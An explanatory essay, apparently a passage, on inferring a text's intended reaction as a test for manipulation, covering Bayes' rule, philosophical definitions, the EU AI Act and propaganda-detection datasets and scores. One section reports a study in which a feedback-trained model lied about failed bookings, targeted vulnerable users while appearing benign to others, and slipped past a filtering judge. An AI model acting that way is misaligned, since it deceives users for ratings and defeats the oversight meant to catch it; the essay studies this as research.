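# Inferring the intended audience reaction as a test for manipulative model outputs

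## What it means to infer an intended reaction

People who write to persuade want a reaction from the reader, such as a purchase, a vote, a feeling of alarm, or another hour on an app. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a lot of persuasive writing. Researchers have started to ask whether software can infer from a text the reaction its producer intended. If so, it might help catch manipulation, which is hard to define and even harder to spot.

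Here is a message that an online shop might send:

> Only two left at this price. The offer ends at midnight, so order now.

The shop wanted the reader to buy that night, as "Order now" makes clear. Presumably it also wanted the reader to worry a little about missing out, and preferred that they not spend the next day comparing prices. Most people work all this out without noticing that they have inferred anything.

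The *intended reaction* is the feeling, belief or action that the text's producer wanted to cause. A *predicted reaction* is the response that a person or model expects from readers, whatever the producer wanted. The *actual reaction* is the response that researchers measure in real readers, for instance as a belief shift, which is the change in a person's stated belief over a conversation. For the shop's message, the intended reaction is a purchase before midnight. A colleague might predict irritation, and the sales log might show that one recipient in three hundred bought anything. Both the prediction and the sales figure can be accurate without changing what the shop intended.

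Intended and predictable reactions can also differ in plain informative writing. A county office that publishes a flood map wants residents to know whether their street floods. Some of them will be frightened, and the office could have predicted that, but it published the map for another reason. A tool that predicts fear and reports it as the office's aim is mistaken. The mistake is easy to make because people usually write what they expect to have the effect they want, so a good prediction of the effect is often a decent guess at the aim.

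### Where a model's aim comes from

An intended reaction is harder to define for a language model than for a human writer, who can at least be asked what they were after. When people say that a chatbot's answer is "optimized" to keep the user talking or to sell something, they may mean that the model was instructed to do this, that the tendency is a by-product of training, or that the model itself represents this as a goal.

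The simplest case is an explicit instruction. A company that runs a shopping assistant can instruct it, in the prompt that precedes every conversation, to steer customers to the house brand. The prompt states the company's aim explicitly, but the customer never sees it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about such steering, defines AI manipulation as a system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user.

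Training can also select for a reaction that nobody asked for. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives during training. They make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a system's decisions, what those decisions affect, and the reward. A system has an incentive to control a variable when a path runs from its decisions through that variable to the reward. For example, if the reward is a user's rating, and the system's decisions affect the user's mood, which in turn affects the rating, then the system has an incentive to control the user's mood.

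A system doesn't always act on an incentive. Training may be too short, or the data too limited, for it to find the rewarded behaviour. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the word "intent" only for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They admit that there is no settled way to measure this. One test they describe is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adjusts to keep its influence. A system that had merely picked up a manipulative phrase from its training data would presumably keep using the phrase.

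Lawyers also have to decide how to attribute an intention to an AI, and they can draw on more sources. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the AI's designers, the product or service, the user, and the AI's foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects shifts the test somewhat from intention towards negligence.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied which behaviors selection by reward produces. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. It talked with simulated users, most of them played by the same kind of model, who gave it the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, and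 repeated the conversations and training until user satisfaction stopped rising. They used 128,000 opening prompts across 28 scenarios in four settings: a therapy-like chat, a booking assistant, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

Within a few rounds, the model began manipulating users, though nobody had asked it to. In the booking setting, a tool fails out of the user's sight, and users who hear about the error tend to rate the assistant badly. The model learned to lie that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the traveller really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice. For the therapy chat, the researchers also varied how many users were "gameable", meaning that they would give harmful encouragement a good rating. Even when only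 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and encouraged their worst impulses. It gave everyone else sensible answers, so a random sample of its conversations would mostly have shown decent counselling.

The usual remedies did worse than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy chat, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the trained model began talking users out of the trip instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognizing.

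Training selected for a thumbs up, but it is unclear whether the model represented that reaction as a goal. When the researchers let it reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always defended the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. This looks a lot like intent, though a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They also had no real users, and they concede that the advice setting, in which the harmful choice turns out pleasantly, is unrealistic. They defend the simulation with the 2% result, arguing that if a small minority is enough, the simulation needn't resemble most people. That seems right about the mechanism, but the size of the minority on any actual product remains unknown.

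### The inference as Bayes' rule

Whichever way an aim got into a text, someone outside the model usually sees only the text and has to reason back to what produced it. Bayes' rule gives the form of that reasoning:

P(aim | text) ∝ P(text | aim) × P(aim)

The left side is the probability of an aim, given the text. On the right, P(text | aim) is how likely a producer with that aim is to write such a text, and P(aim), the prior, is how common the aim was to begin with. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One computes the product for every candidate aim and divides each product by the sum of them all, so the probabilities add up to one.

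Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the messages in an inbox are meant to inform and 10% are meant to sell. A false deadline appears in 2% of the informing messages, because someone misremembered a date, and in 40% of the selling ones. Selling messages with a false deadline therefore make up 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 of the inbox, and informing messages with one make up 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. The probability that a message with a false deadline is meant to sell is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.018), or about 0.69.

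One clue raises the probability of selling from 10% to 69%, because the clue is twenty times as common among sellers as among informers. With equal numbers of sellers and informers, the probability would have been 95%. The prior therefore matters a great deal, and it becomes a practical problem when manipulation is rare among the texts a detector has to check.

The same example shows how the inference can fail. A message without a false deadline still has about a 6% chance of coming from a seller, not far below the initial 10%, because most sellers in this example don't use one. If sellers learn to use false deadlines no more often than informers do, a false deadline is no longer evidence of selling, and the estimate stays at 10%. Something similar happened to the booking assistant after filtering. An outright lie about a booking is strong evidence that something is wrong, whereas a considerate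 assistant might well ask about the weather. Knowing that a booking attempt had just failed would change the probabilities again, so a detector with access to the tool's log has much better evidence than one with only the message.

### Why naming the aim is not enough

A fire alarm is meant to frighten people into complying immediately. So is a call from someone who pretends to be from the bank and warns that the account will be empty within the hour. Even someone who could infer intentions perfectly would describe the intended reactions to the alarm and the call in much the same terms.

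A true fire warning and a false one may be meant to produce the same reaction, but the facts support that reaction only if there is a fire. This support is the reaction's *warrant*. If a shop's offer really ends at midnight, a customer's hurry is warranted, at least for someone who wanted the product anyway. If the countdown restarts every morning, the hurry has no warrant, even though the two messages may be identical. The worked example above hid this difficulty because calling the deadline "false" assumed that somebody had already checked it.

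A reaction can also be unwarranted when every sentence that prompts it is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes, leaving you with a fear out of proportion to the risk of the flight. *Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021) gives a subtler example. Someone asks whether Peter has finished his homework, and the speaker answers that he has done some exercises. That is literally true even if Peter has done them all, but the listener will conclude that he hasn't, and the speaker can later deny having said so. "Only two left at this price" could mislead in the same way if a thousand more arrive tomorrow at that price.

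### What accounts of manipulation add

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. Irving has tried giving her reasons, without success. He might now charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or stir up an emotion that makes X look better than it is. Irving has the same aim whether he uses these tactics or gives reasons, so his aim can't be what separates manipulation from persuasion. Philosophers have proposed several other ways to distinguish the two.

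Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason is either too narrow or too broad. Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would be a pure case, but none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reason completely. If the definition is loosened to cover any non-rational influence, it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does and a smart outfit for a job interview. One could answer that appeals to emotion may be rational, but one would still have to say which of them are, which was the original question.

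Others define manipulation by its covertness. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum call it hidden influence, and Carroll and colleagues lean toward the same view. On this view, influence that someone notices is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Noggle's counterexamples are hard to answer. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. These cases don't seem to be coercion either, since the target can still say no.

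Noggle's earlier proposal, from 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make a belief, desire or emotion fall short of its ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it is "not appropriate to the situation". This proposal comes closest to warrant, and it correctly separates the fire alarm from the fake bank call. It has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which need not produce a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Its defenders also disagree about whether the state must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The difference matters a lot for software, because the first version requires checking the facts, while the second requires knowing what the producer believed, which is much harder to establish for a language model.

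Nagging fits better with accounts of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. An early example, from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a physician who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to avoid upsetting the physician. Hardly anyone claims that pressure covers all manipulation, and several philosophers have settled for defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

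Definitions of manipulation differ on whether the hearer must be harmed. Reboul defines it as getting a hearer to do or believe something they otherwise wouldn't, to the speaker's benefit, whether or not the hearer loses by it. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (Garassino, Masia and colleagues, 2024) builds on Reboul's earlier work but reserves the word for exploitative cases, in which the speaker gains and the hearer loses. This is partly a choice of terms, but it determines which texts a dataset includes. Requiring a loss also means comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and Carroll and colleagues show how hard that comparison is to make. A program that picks the order of a student's maths exercises deliberately changes the student's beliefs for the better, so a change in beliefs isn't harmful in itself. Judging harm requires a view of how the person would have developed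 without the system and which developments count as good.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, folded several of these ideas into a definition meant for language models. A model's communication is manipulative if a human registers it and then responds in a way that benefits the model, and does so for one of these reasons:

- the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
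- the human adopted a faulty mental state;
- the human was under pressure, facing a cost from the model for refusing.

"Benefit" can mean more reward or less loss under the model's training objective. This definition doesn't require intent, so it avoids the argument about what a model wants. It fits the booking assistant well, because the user believed a lie and the rating went up. It is also very broad. Kenton and colleagues concede that it includes the smoking pictures, jokes and plot twists, but say that for safety reasons they would rather know about all such behaviour.

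Kenton's definition also requires the human to respond. A message that moves nobody is not manipulative, however hard its producer tried, so even a skilled reader could not tell from the text alone whether it is manipulative. An account based on attempts depends on the intended reaction instead of the actual one.

European law covers both objective and effect. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, as worded after the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A distorting effect can therefore meet that part of the test without proof that anyone wanted it, although the word "purposefully" still applies to the manipulative techniques. The distortion must also appreciably impair people's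 ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, stresses that all the conditions must be met, and gives as one example a chatbot that promotes self-harm to its users. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that general-purpose chatbots can fall under the ban but call for a narrow reading, because the fines are the Act's highest. The shop with the midnight deadline very probably falls outside the ban, because overpaying for a toaster is not significant harm.

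### Detectors and their scores

The tools researchers have tried on this problem differ in the information they use. A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to judge whether a text has some property. Both use the text and any context the researchers supply.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers collect the activations for many labelled texts and train the probe to predict the labels from them. The most common kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Accurate predictions show that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the model uses that information.

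What a probe can detect depends on which model it is attached to. If the model only reads a finished text, a probe can detect little beyond what the text reveals. A probe on the model that wrote the text might in principle also detect a goal that the text does not reveal. Carroll and colleagues mention work on game-playing agents in which patterns of activation tracked facts about the game, such as the status of the flag in capture-the-flag, which gives this possibility some support. They also warn that a model may use different concepts from people, and that its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone even when influence is the result.

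Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, 100 of them manipulative, and a detector flags 80 texts, 60 of them correctly. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its *recall*, the share of manipulative texts it finds, is 60/100 = 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. It drops sharply if either one is poor, so a detector can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, here 20 out of 900, or about 2.2%.

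All of these depend on the threshold for raising a flag, but *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulative text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

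## Propaganda techniques and the emotions they aim at

A text classifier can learn to recognize intentions only from labelled examples. Propaganda is an obvious place to look for such examples because the word implies intent. In 1938 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American research group, defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions". Yet the builders of the main datasets chose not to label intent. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), the report on an early competition, explains that intent is not easy to prove, but that one can look for specific techniques in the language.

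A *technique label* is a tag for a rhetorical device, such as name calling or an appeal to fear. Many of these devices have a fairly obvious purpose, so the labels might also roughly indicate what writers wanted their readers to feel.

### How annotators build a propaganda corpus

Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues collected 451 news articles for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). More than four-fifths came from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic, and the rest came from outlets that it doesn't. Annotators marked every stretch of text (a *span*) in which they saw a propaganda technique and gave it one of 18 labels. Earlier datasets had mostly labelled whole articles according to the outlet, which mislabels any ordinary story that a propagandistic outlet runs.

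Da San Martino and colleagues first tried paying members of the public to label propaganda. The average annotator could not set aside their own views, and was unlikely to label a clear case as propaganda if they agreed with it. The researchers instead hired six professionals, who needed 395 hours. The failure of the first attempt suggests that asking readers what effect a text is meant to have may be unreliable, since those who agree with it may be the least likely to notice.

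The professional annotators also disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with the statistic γ (gamma), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two pairs of annotators worked independently, each pair on its own half of the articles. Their γ was 0.30 and 0.34 for where the propaganda was, and fell to 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique labels also had to match. The drop is small, so the annotators disagreed mostly about whether a passage used a technique at all, and seldom about which one.

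Each pair of annotators then met with a third person to settle their differences. The final corpus keeps 53% of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had marked. Da San Martino and colleagues take this to mean that annotators had often missed an instance. That is surely part of the explanation, but they also rejected nearly half of these instances after discussion, so a single trained reader's impression of propaganda is weak evidence by itself.

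*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) reports an average γ of 0.6 for a larger version of the corpus. This figure compares each annotator with the final labels, which the same annotators had helped to decide, so it may not be the big improvement it appears to be.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams test their programs on shared data. Forty-four teams took part in the 2020 task, which used 536 articles with 8,981 labelled spans. The organizers merged or dropped the rarest techniques, leaving 14 labels.

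In one half of the task, a program had to find the spans of text that contained propaganda. The best F1 was about 52 out of 100, though the organizers later found a bug in the scoring program that hardly affected the ranking. In the other half, the organizers supplied the spans and the program only had to name the technique. The best program named 62% of them correctly. It scored 77 on loaded language (words with a strong emotional charge), 45 on appeals to fear, and 8 on a merged label that includes *bandwagon*, the argument that everyone else is doing it. The last score is low partly because bandwagon is rare. The 2019 corpus has 17 instances of it, compared with 2,547 of loaded language. The 62% doesn't measure how often the program would mistake other text for propaganda, because annotators had already marked every span in the test as propaganda.

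A later competition, SemEval-2023 Task 3, moved to news in several languages, with 23 techniques in six groups. *SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Dimitrov, 2024) describes a competition on memes, with 22 techniques arranged in a hierarchy and submissions from 48 teams. One part used only the words in the meme and 20 of the labels. *EURECOM at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (2024) reports that a French team's programs did best when they could also answer with a broader category from the hierarchy. Broad categories are presumably easier to get right, and they may be nearly as useful for inferring what a writer wanted.

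*When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda written by language models, cites three papers from 2024 in which prompted general-purpose models did much worse than smaller models trained on the labels. That gap has since closed, at least on the 2020 corpus. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), Creanga, Lihor and Dinu got an F1 of 63.6 by prompting Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 and 63.2 by training DeBERTa, a much smaller model.

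Creanga and colleagues present both results as improvements on the winning score from 2020, but they changed the task. The 2020 task was to name the technique in a given span, while their models received a whole article and listed the techniques that occurred anywhere in it. This makes it easier to score well on common techniques. Loaded language appears several times in a typical article of this corpus, so a model could do very well on it by always marking it as present, and Gemini's 0.94 on that label is less impressive than it looks. Gemini scored 0.64 on appeals to fear and 0.18 on bandwagon.

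When asked only to list the techniques, GPT-4.1 found 71% of those that annotators had marked, and 54% of its answers were correct. When the researchers also asked it to explain why each technique was present, it found 95%, but only 37% of its answers were correct. This bears on language-model judges in general, because a model asked for reasons can apparently produce them even for wrong labels. Stronger models than those tested were available by the time the paper came out in October 2026, and they may well do better, but they would have to match labels that people settled on through long arguments after agreeing on rather little at first.

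### Which reaction each technique seeks

Sorted by the reaction they seem to seek, the main labels look like this:

| Reaction | Labels that seem to fit | Where the fit breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Leaves open what the fear is for |
| Anger | Name calling, loaded language | Both also cover praise |
| Conformity | Bandwagon, flag-waving | In 2020, bandwagon shares a label with its near-opposite |
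| Deference | Appeal to authority | Includes testimonials from people with no authority |
| Haste | Appeal to time | Missing from the 2019 and 2020 lists |

The second row is the biggest problem for inferring the intended reaction from a technique label. By definition, loaded language can have positive or negative implications, and name calling can label someone as something the audience fears, hates or loves. Together they make up just over half of all instances in the 2019 corpus, so in about half the cases the label doesn't show whether the reader was supposed to like or dislike the person described. "Exaggeration or minimization" has the same problem, since people exaggerate a danger to alarm and minimize it to reassure.

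The competition organizers used one label for bandwagon, where a writer urges readers to support something because others do, and *reductio ad Hitlerum*, where a writer urges readers to reject something because hated people support it. Merging them made sense for a competition because both were rare in the data and both rely on who else holds a view. But even a correct prediction of the merged label doesn't show whether the writer wanted readers to support something or reject it.

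Appeal to fear is the technique that comes closest to naming a reaction. By definition, the writer builds support for an idea by instilling anxiety about an alternative, but the label covers only the anxiety and doesn't specify the idea. Two articles might both frighten readers about crime, one to win votes for longer sentences and the other to sell burglar alarms. Knowing the emotion is enough for some purposes, but others require knowing the aim behind it, which the MALINT dataset labels directly for disinformation.

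Haste matters a great deal in sales and fraud, but the 2019 and 2020 lists have no obvious label for the shop's midnight deadline from the previous section. The 2023 list adds "appeal to time", for claims that the moment has come to act. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (Iyer and Sycara, 2019) includes a better match, "scarcity", which covers rarity, urgency and passing opportunities.

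Their list of 14 tactics comes from research on persuasion rather than propaganda, and several entries explicitly refer to a reaction, such as the promise that you will think better of yourself. They also separate the attempt to persuade from the other person's uptake of it, which is the distinction between intended and actual reactions, and they label only the attempt. Pairs of online workers agreed on about 65% of the labels, but their job was easier than the news annotators' because a program had already picked out the arguments.

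No list of propaganda techniques is definitive. One author counted seven in 1939, another counts at least 24, and Wikipedia listed 67 in February 2019 and 69 that May.

### Asking a model which emotion a text aims at

One can also check for the emotion directly, without identifying a technique. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ExTax* as part of a system for detecting disinformation, which they define as false or misleading information intended to harm the public or make money. They ask a language model whether a text contains emotional manipulation aimed at fear, anger, hope, anxiety or sadness. If the model answers yes, it must add a one-sentence explanation beginning "This post contains language that may be intended to make you feel", followed by the emotion. They instruct the model to answer no when it isn't sure.

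The prompt asks directly about intended reactions, but it also asks about manipulation, because it describes the five emotions as ways to bypass rational thinking. A model therefore has no way to report that a text is meant to frighten people and that the fear is warranted. The definitions are also inconsistent about whether an emotion is warranted. Hope is defined as often involving "unverified cures", so the model has to form some view of the evidence. The definition of fear covers immediate risks and serious health concerns, but doesn't address whether they are real.

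Five of the 17 labels in ExTax are emotions. Six are groups of persuasion techniques from the 2023 list, and the last six are *narrative roles*, which describe how a text casts the people in it, for instance as victims, aggressors or secret plotters. No existing dataset had all three kinds of label, so Luo and colleagues used four language models to produce the labels: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Qwen3.6 Flash.

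The four models often disagree, and the researchers turn their votes into a single number:

target = p(1 − αH) + 0.5αH

p is the share of models whose answer was yes. H is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when all four agree and 1 when they split evenly, and α is a constant set to about 0.19. If three of the four label a post as aiming at fear, p is 0.75, H is about 0.81, and the target is 0.71. The formula moves disputed labels slightly towards 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty.

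Next, the researchers train small add-ons to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict these targets from the text. Another component uses the 17 predictions and RoBERTa's representation of the text to classify the text as disinformation or not. The four large models are needed only to make the training labels. In use, the emotion scores are RoBERTa's estimates of what those models would have produced.

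Luo and colleagues trained ExTax on news articles and tweets about COVID-19, and tested it on those and on three other collections covering general news, European political topics and pro-Kremlin narratives. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for disinformation and real news. ExTax scored 0.846 overall. The best competitor, a method that gives a language model an emotionally similar example to compare with, scored 0.826, and plain RoBERTa scored 0.814. Nearly all of ExTax's advantage over the prompted methods comes from short posts, where it scored 0.955. On full articles it scored 0.797 and came fourth, although Luo and colleagues call it the runner-up in their text.

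Luo and colleagues did not test their system without the emotion labels, so their other tests give only indirect evidence of what those labels add. They built the system up in steps, on one random seed (one setting of the chance elements in training). The step that added all 17 labels, together with the machinery for combining them with the text, raised macro F1 from 0.779 to 0.790. That gain of 0.011 equals the standard deviation of the finished system's overall score across three seeds. Only five of the 17 labels are for emotion, so their share of the gain could be close to nothing.

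Another test suggests that the labels matter even less. The researchers repeated the training with labels from one language model at a time. RoBERTa learned to reproduce GPT-5 mini's labels moderately well, with an average F1 of 0.50, and Grok's badly, with 0.26. Yet the system trained on Grok's labels was slightly better at detecting disinformation, scoring 0.838 against 0.826. If the labels worked by helping the detector recognize what the writer wanted the reader to feel, how well it learned them should have mattered more. The number of extra learned vectors in the final component, a purely technical setting, had a much bigger effect. The score was 0.754 with one vector, 0.864 with two and 0.842 with three.

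The labels may still be useful as explanations. In Luo and colleagues' data, disinformation shows more anger and fear than real news, and more attacks on people's reputations. A moderator might find it helpful to read that a post seems meant to cause anger, and why. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tried this with moderators or fact-checkers.

### Guilt trips and memes

People use emotions on one another more directly in conversation than in news articles, which address a crowd. In *From Detection to Explanation*, Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) collected 238 Polish dialogues in which people do this. The 11 labels include guilt, shame, embarrassment, fear and anticipated regret, so the label often names the intended reaction. Several labels also cover the kind of pressure that the propaganda lists mostly leave out. For instance, "show disappointment"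 would fit the physician who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the physician.

Two annotators marked each dialogue, and then one of three psychologists with doctorates in the field corrected the result. OpenAI's o3 was the best at identifying which techniques a dialogue contained, with an F1 of 0.51. GPT-4o scored 0.22, mostly because it missed so many. Once a model had named a technique correctly, it was fairly good at locating the passage, with an F1 of up to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score for both steps combined, at 0.28. These are older models, but the test was also lenient, because the researchers had kept only dialogues in which at least one model had got something right. Every dialogue contains a technique, so the scores don't measure how often a model would wrongly flag a conversation that contains none.

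Part of the difficulty may be that models choose a label without considering what anyone in the text is thinking. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts based on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. One of its 24 tasks was to name the persuasion techniques in 550 memes from a 2021 SemEval competition. For this and other tasks at the same level, the prompt has the model relate an emotion to its context, such as a communicative goal, before it answers.

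With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on the memes rose from 49 to 59, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 47 to 56. GPT-4o gained less than four points and GPT-4.1 only two. Across the benchmark, the theory-of-mind prompts also beat a plain instruction to think step by step, which suggests that the gains don't come only from longer reasoning. Weaker models did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

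Reasoning about minds seems to help at least some models name propaganda techniques. This is probably the best evidence in this line of work that intended reactions and technique labels are related. It is less useful for detecting manipulation, though, because a detector would have to work in the opposite direction, from the technique to a judgment about the person using it.

### Honest texts that use the same devices

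A detector that treats sadness, guilt or worry as a sign of manipulation will flag some clearly defensible persuasion. ExTax defines its sadness label as language about the suffering of helpless victims that triggers sympathy, sorrow or moral guilt. That definition almost perfectly describes a famine relief charity's appeal, which shows hungry children to make readers feel sad and perhaps a little guilty. A health department that warns about measles wants parents to worry.

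The datasets' own examples show that a message can use a listed technique without being objectionable. To explain name calling, the organizers of the 2020 task use a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus emergency "Public Enemy Number 1". The label is correct, and the warning was justified. Markiewicz and colleagues illustrate "power of the word love" with a dialogue in which one person holds a knife and talks of death as the only solution. The other asks them to put the knife down and says "I can love you". Most people would forgive the technique here, even if the speaker were insincere.

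Defenders of technique labels can answer that a label was never meant as a judgment of the whole text. Da San Martino and colleagues hoped in 2019 that the labels would teach readers to spot the devices themselves, and a reader who notices name calling in a health warning can still decide to heed it. Defenders can also answer that a detector can look at combinations. Honest campaigns may appeal to fear, but they less often also accuse anyone of secretly plotting. ExTax learns from such combinations, so a single emotion label isn't enough for it to flag a text.

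However, the full system produces more false alarms. On the seed that Luo and colleagues used for their step-by-step tests, it flagged 12% of the real news as disinformation, while the simple version without the 17 labels flagged 7%. The full system caught 81% of the disinformation, and the simple version caught 60%.

If 50 of 1,000 articles were disinformation, the full system would catch about 40 of them and flag about 112 real ones, so roughly three out of four flags would be wrong. The version with two extra learned vectors instead of three had a false-positive rate of just under 5%, caught 75% of the disinformation, and had the best macro F1. Luo and colleagues rejected it because it tended to classify texts as real, but a charity would probably have chosen it.

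Creanga and colleagues' results imply a higher rate for technique labels. When they asked GPT-4o which techniques an article contained, it wrongly reported 38% of the techniques that annotators had not marked. Both this figure and ExTax's come mainly from news and social media posts. The rate could easily be higher for charity appeals, because they rely mostly on emotion.

Better models could reduce these errors but would not remove the objection, because the corpus deliberately leaves out whether an emotional appeal is warranted. Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that annotators could judge from the text alone. They excluded *card stacking*, the selective presentation of facts, because spotting it would mean comparing the text with other sources. A program that reproduced their labels perfectly would give a true fire warning and a false one the same label.

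Some of the labels still depend on facts. An annotator needs some idea of a thing's actual size to call a description of it exaggerated, and some idea of the other causes to call an explanation oversimplified. Programs also seem to do worse on these labels. The winner of the 2020 task scored 45 on appeals to fear but only 34 on exaggeration and minimization, although the 2019 corpus has more examples of exaggeration than of appeals to fear to learn from. It scored 23 on causal oversimplification. An exception is the black-and-white fallacy, on which it scored 49 even though that label depends on whether other options exist. Still, the organizers' example of minimization is Donald Trump's statement in February 2020 that the coronavirus "risk to the American people remains very low", and labeling it correctly at the time required knowing how high the risk was.

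## Misinfo Reaction Frames: predicting how readers respond to headlines

People can describe in their own words what a text implies and how readers will respond, instead of choosing labels from a fixed list of techniques. In *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues (2021) collected such descriptions for 25,164 headlines about Covid-19, climate change and cancer, then trained language models to write them for new headlines. The work is old for this field, since its revised version appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT. But it was an early attempt to predict reactions directly, and it shows what happens when researchers record a writer's intent as readers perceive it.

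### What a reaction frame contains

A *reaction frame* describes a headline along six dimensions. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate them with the conspiracy headline "Epidemics and cases of disease in the 21st century are 'staged'".

| Dimension | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writer intent | What readers think the writer is implying | "they are lying to us" |
| Reader perception | How readers would feel | "feel distrust" |
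| Reader action | What readers would do | "not trust the government" |
| Likelihood of spread | How likely people are to read or share the article, from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Perceived label | Whether the headline looks real or false to readers | Misinformation |
| True label | Whether it comes from real news or misinformation | Misinformation |

Reader perception and reader action are predicted reactions. Writer intent is a statement the writer seems to imply, which is not quite an aim. For example, the implied statement "They are lying to us" could come from a writer who wanted people to refuse a vaccine, vote for somebody or buy a book.

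Gabriel and colleagues recruited annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They admitted only US workers with a good record and dropped anyone who told real news from misinformation less than 70% of the time, which left 80 people. For each headline, the annotators went through seven themes, such as health treatments or government, and wrote up to three implications for every theme that seemed relevant. They also wrote down readers' likely feelings and actions. In total, they produced 69,885 distinct implications.

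Pairs of annotators agreed 79% of the time on whether a headline was real or misinformation. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Readers agreed 79% of the time on whether a headline was real or false, with a kappa of 0.51, which is usually called moderate agreement. This kappa implies a chance agreement of about 57%, since (0.79 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.51. Both figures cover only the real-or-false label, so it's unclear how often two readers saw the same intent in a headline.

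The selection of annotators also matters. Da San Martino and colleagues found that people tend to overlook propaganda they agree with, and the 70% rule removed the people most often fooled by misinformation. Those who remained were mostly white and well educated, and often got their news from the *New York Times* or CNN. They may be better than most people at guessing a writer's intent, but they are probably worse at predicting how a false story's intended audience would react.

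Where annotators' responses lacked a feeling or an action, Gabriel and colleagues filled it in by a rule. For example, a headline that looked false and unlikely to spread received a random entry from a short list that included "feel lied to" and "feel suspicious".

### Training GPT-2 and T5

The researchers trained two families of language models from 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5. A single model can predict all six dimensions because of *control tokens*, which are special symbols that the researchers add to the input:

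headline + dimension token + topic token → answer

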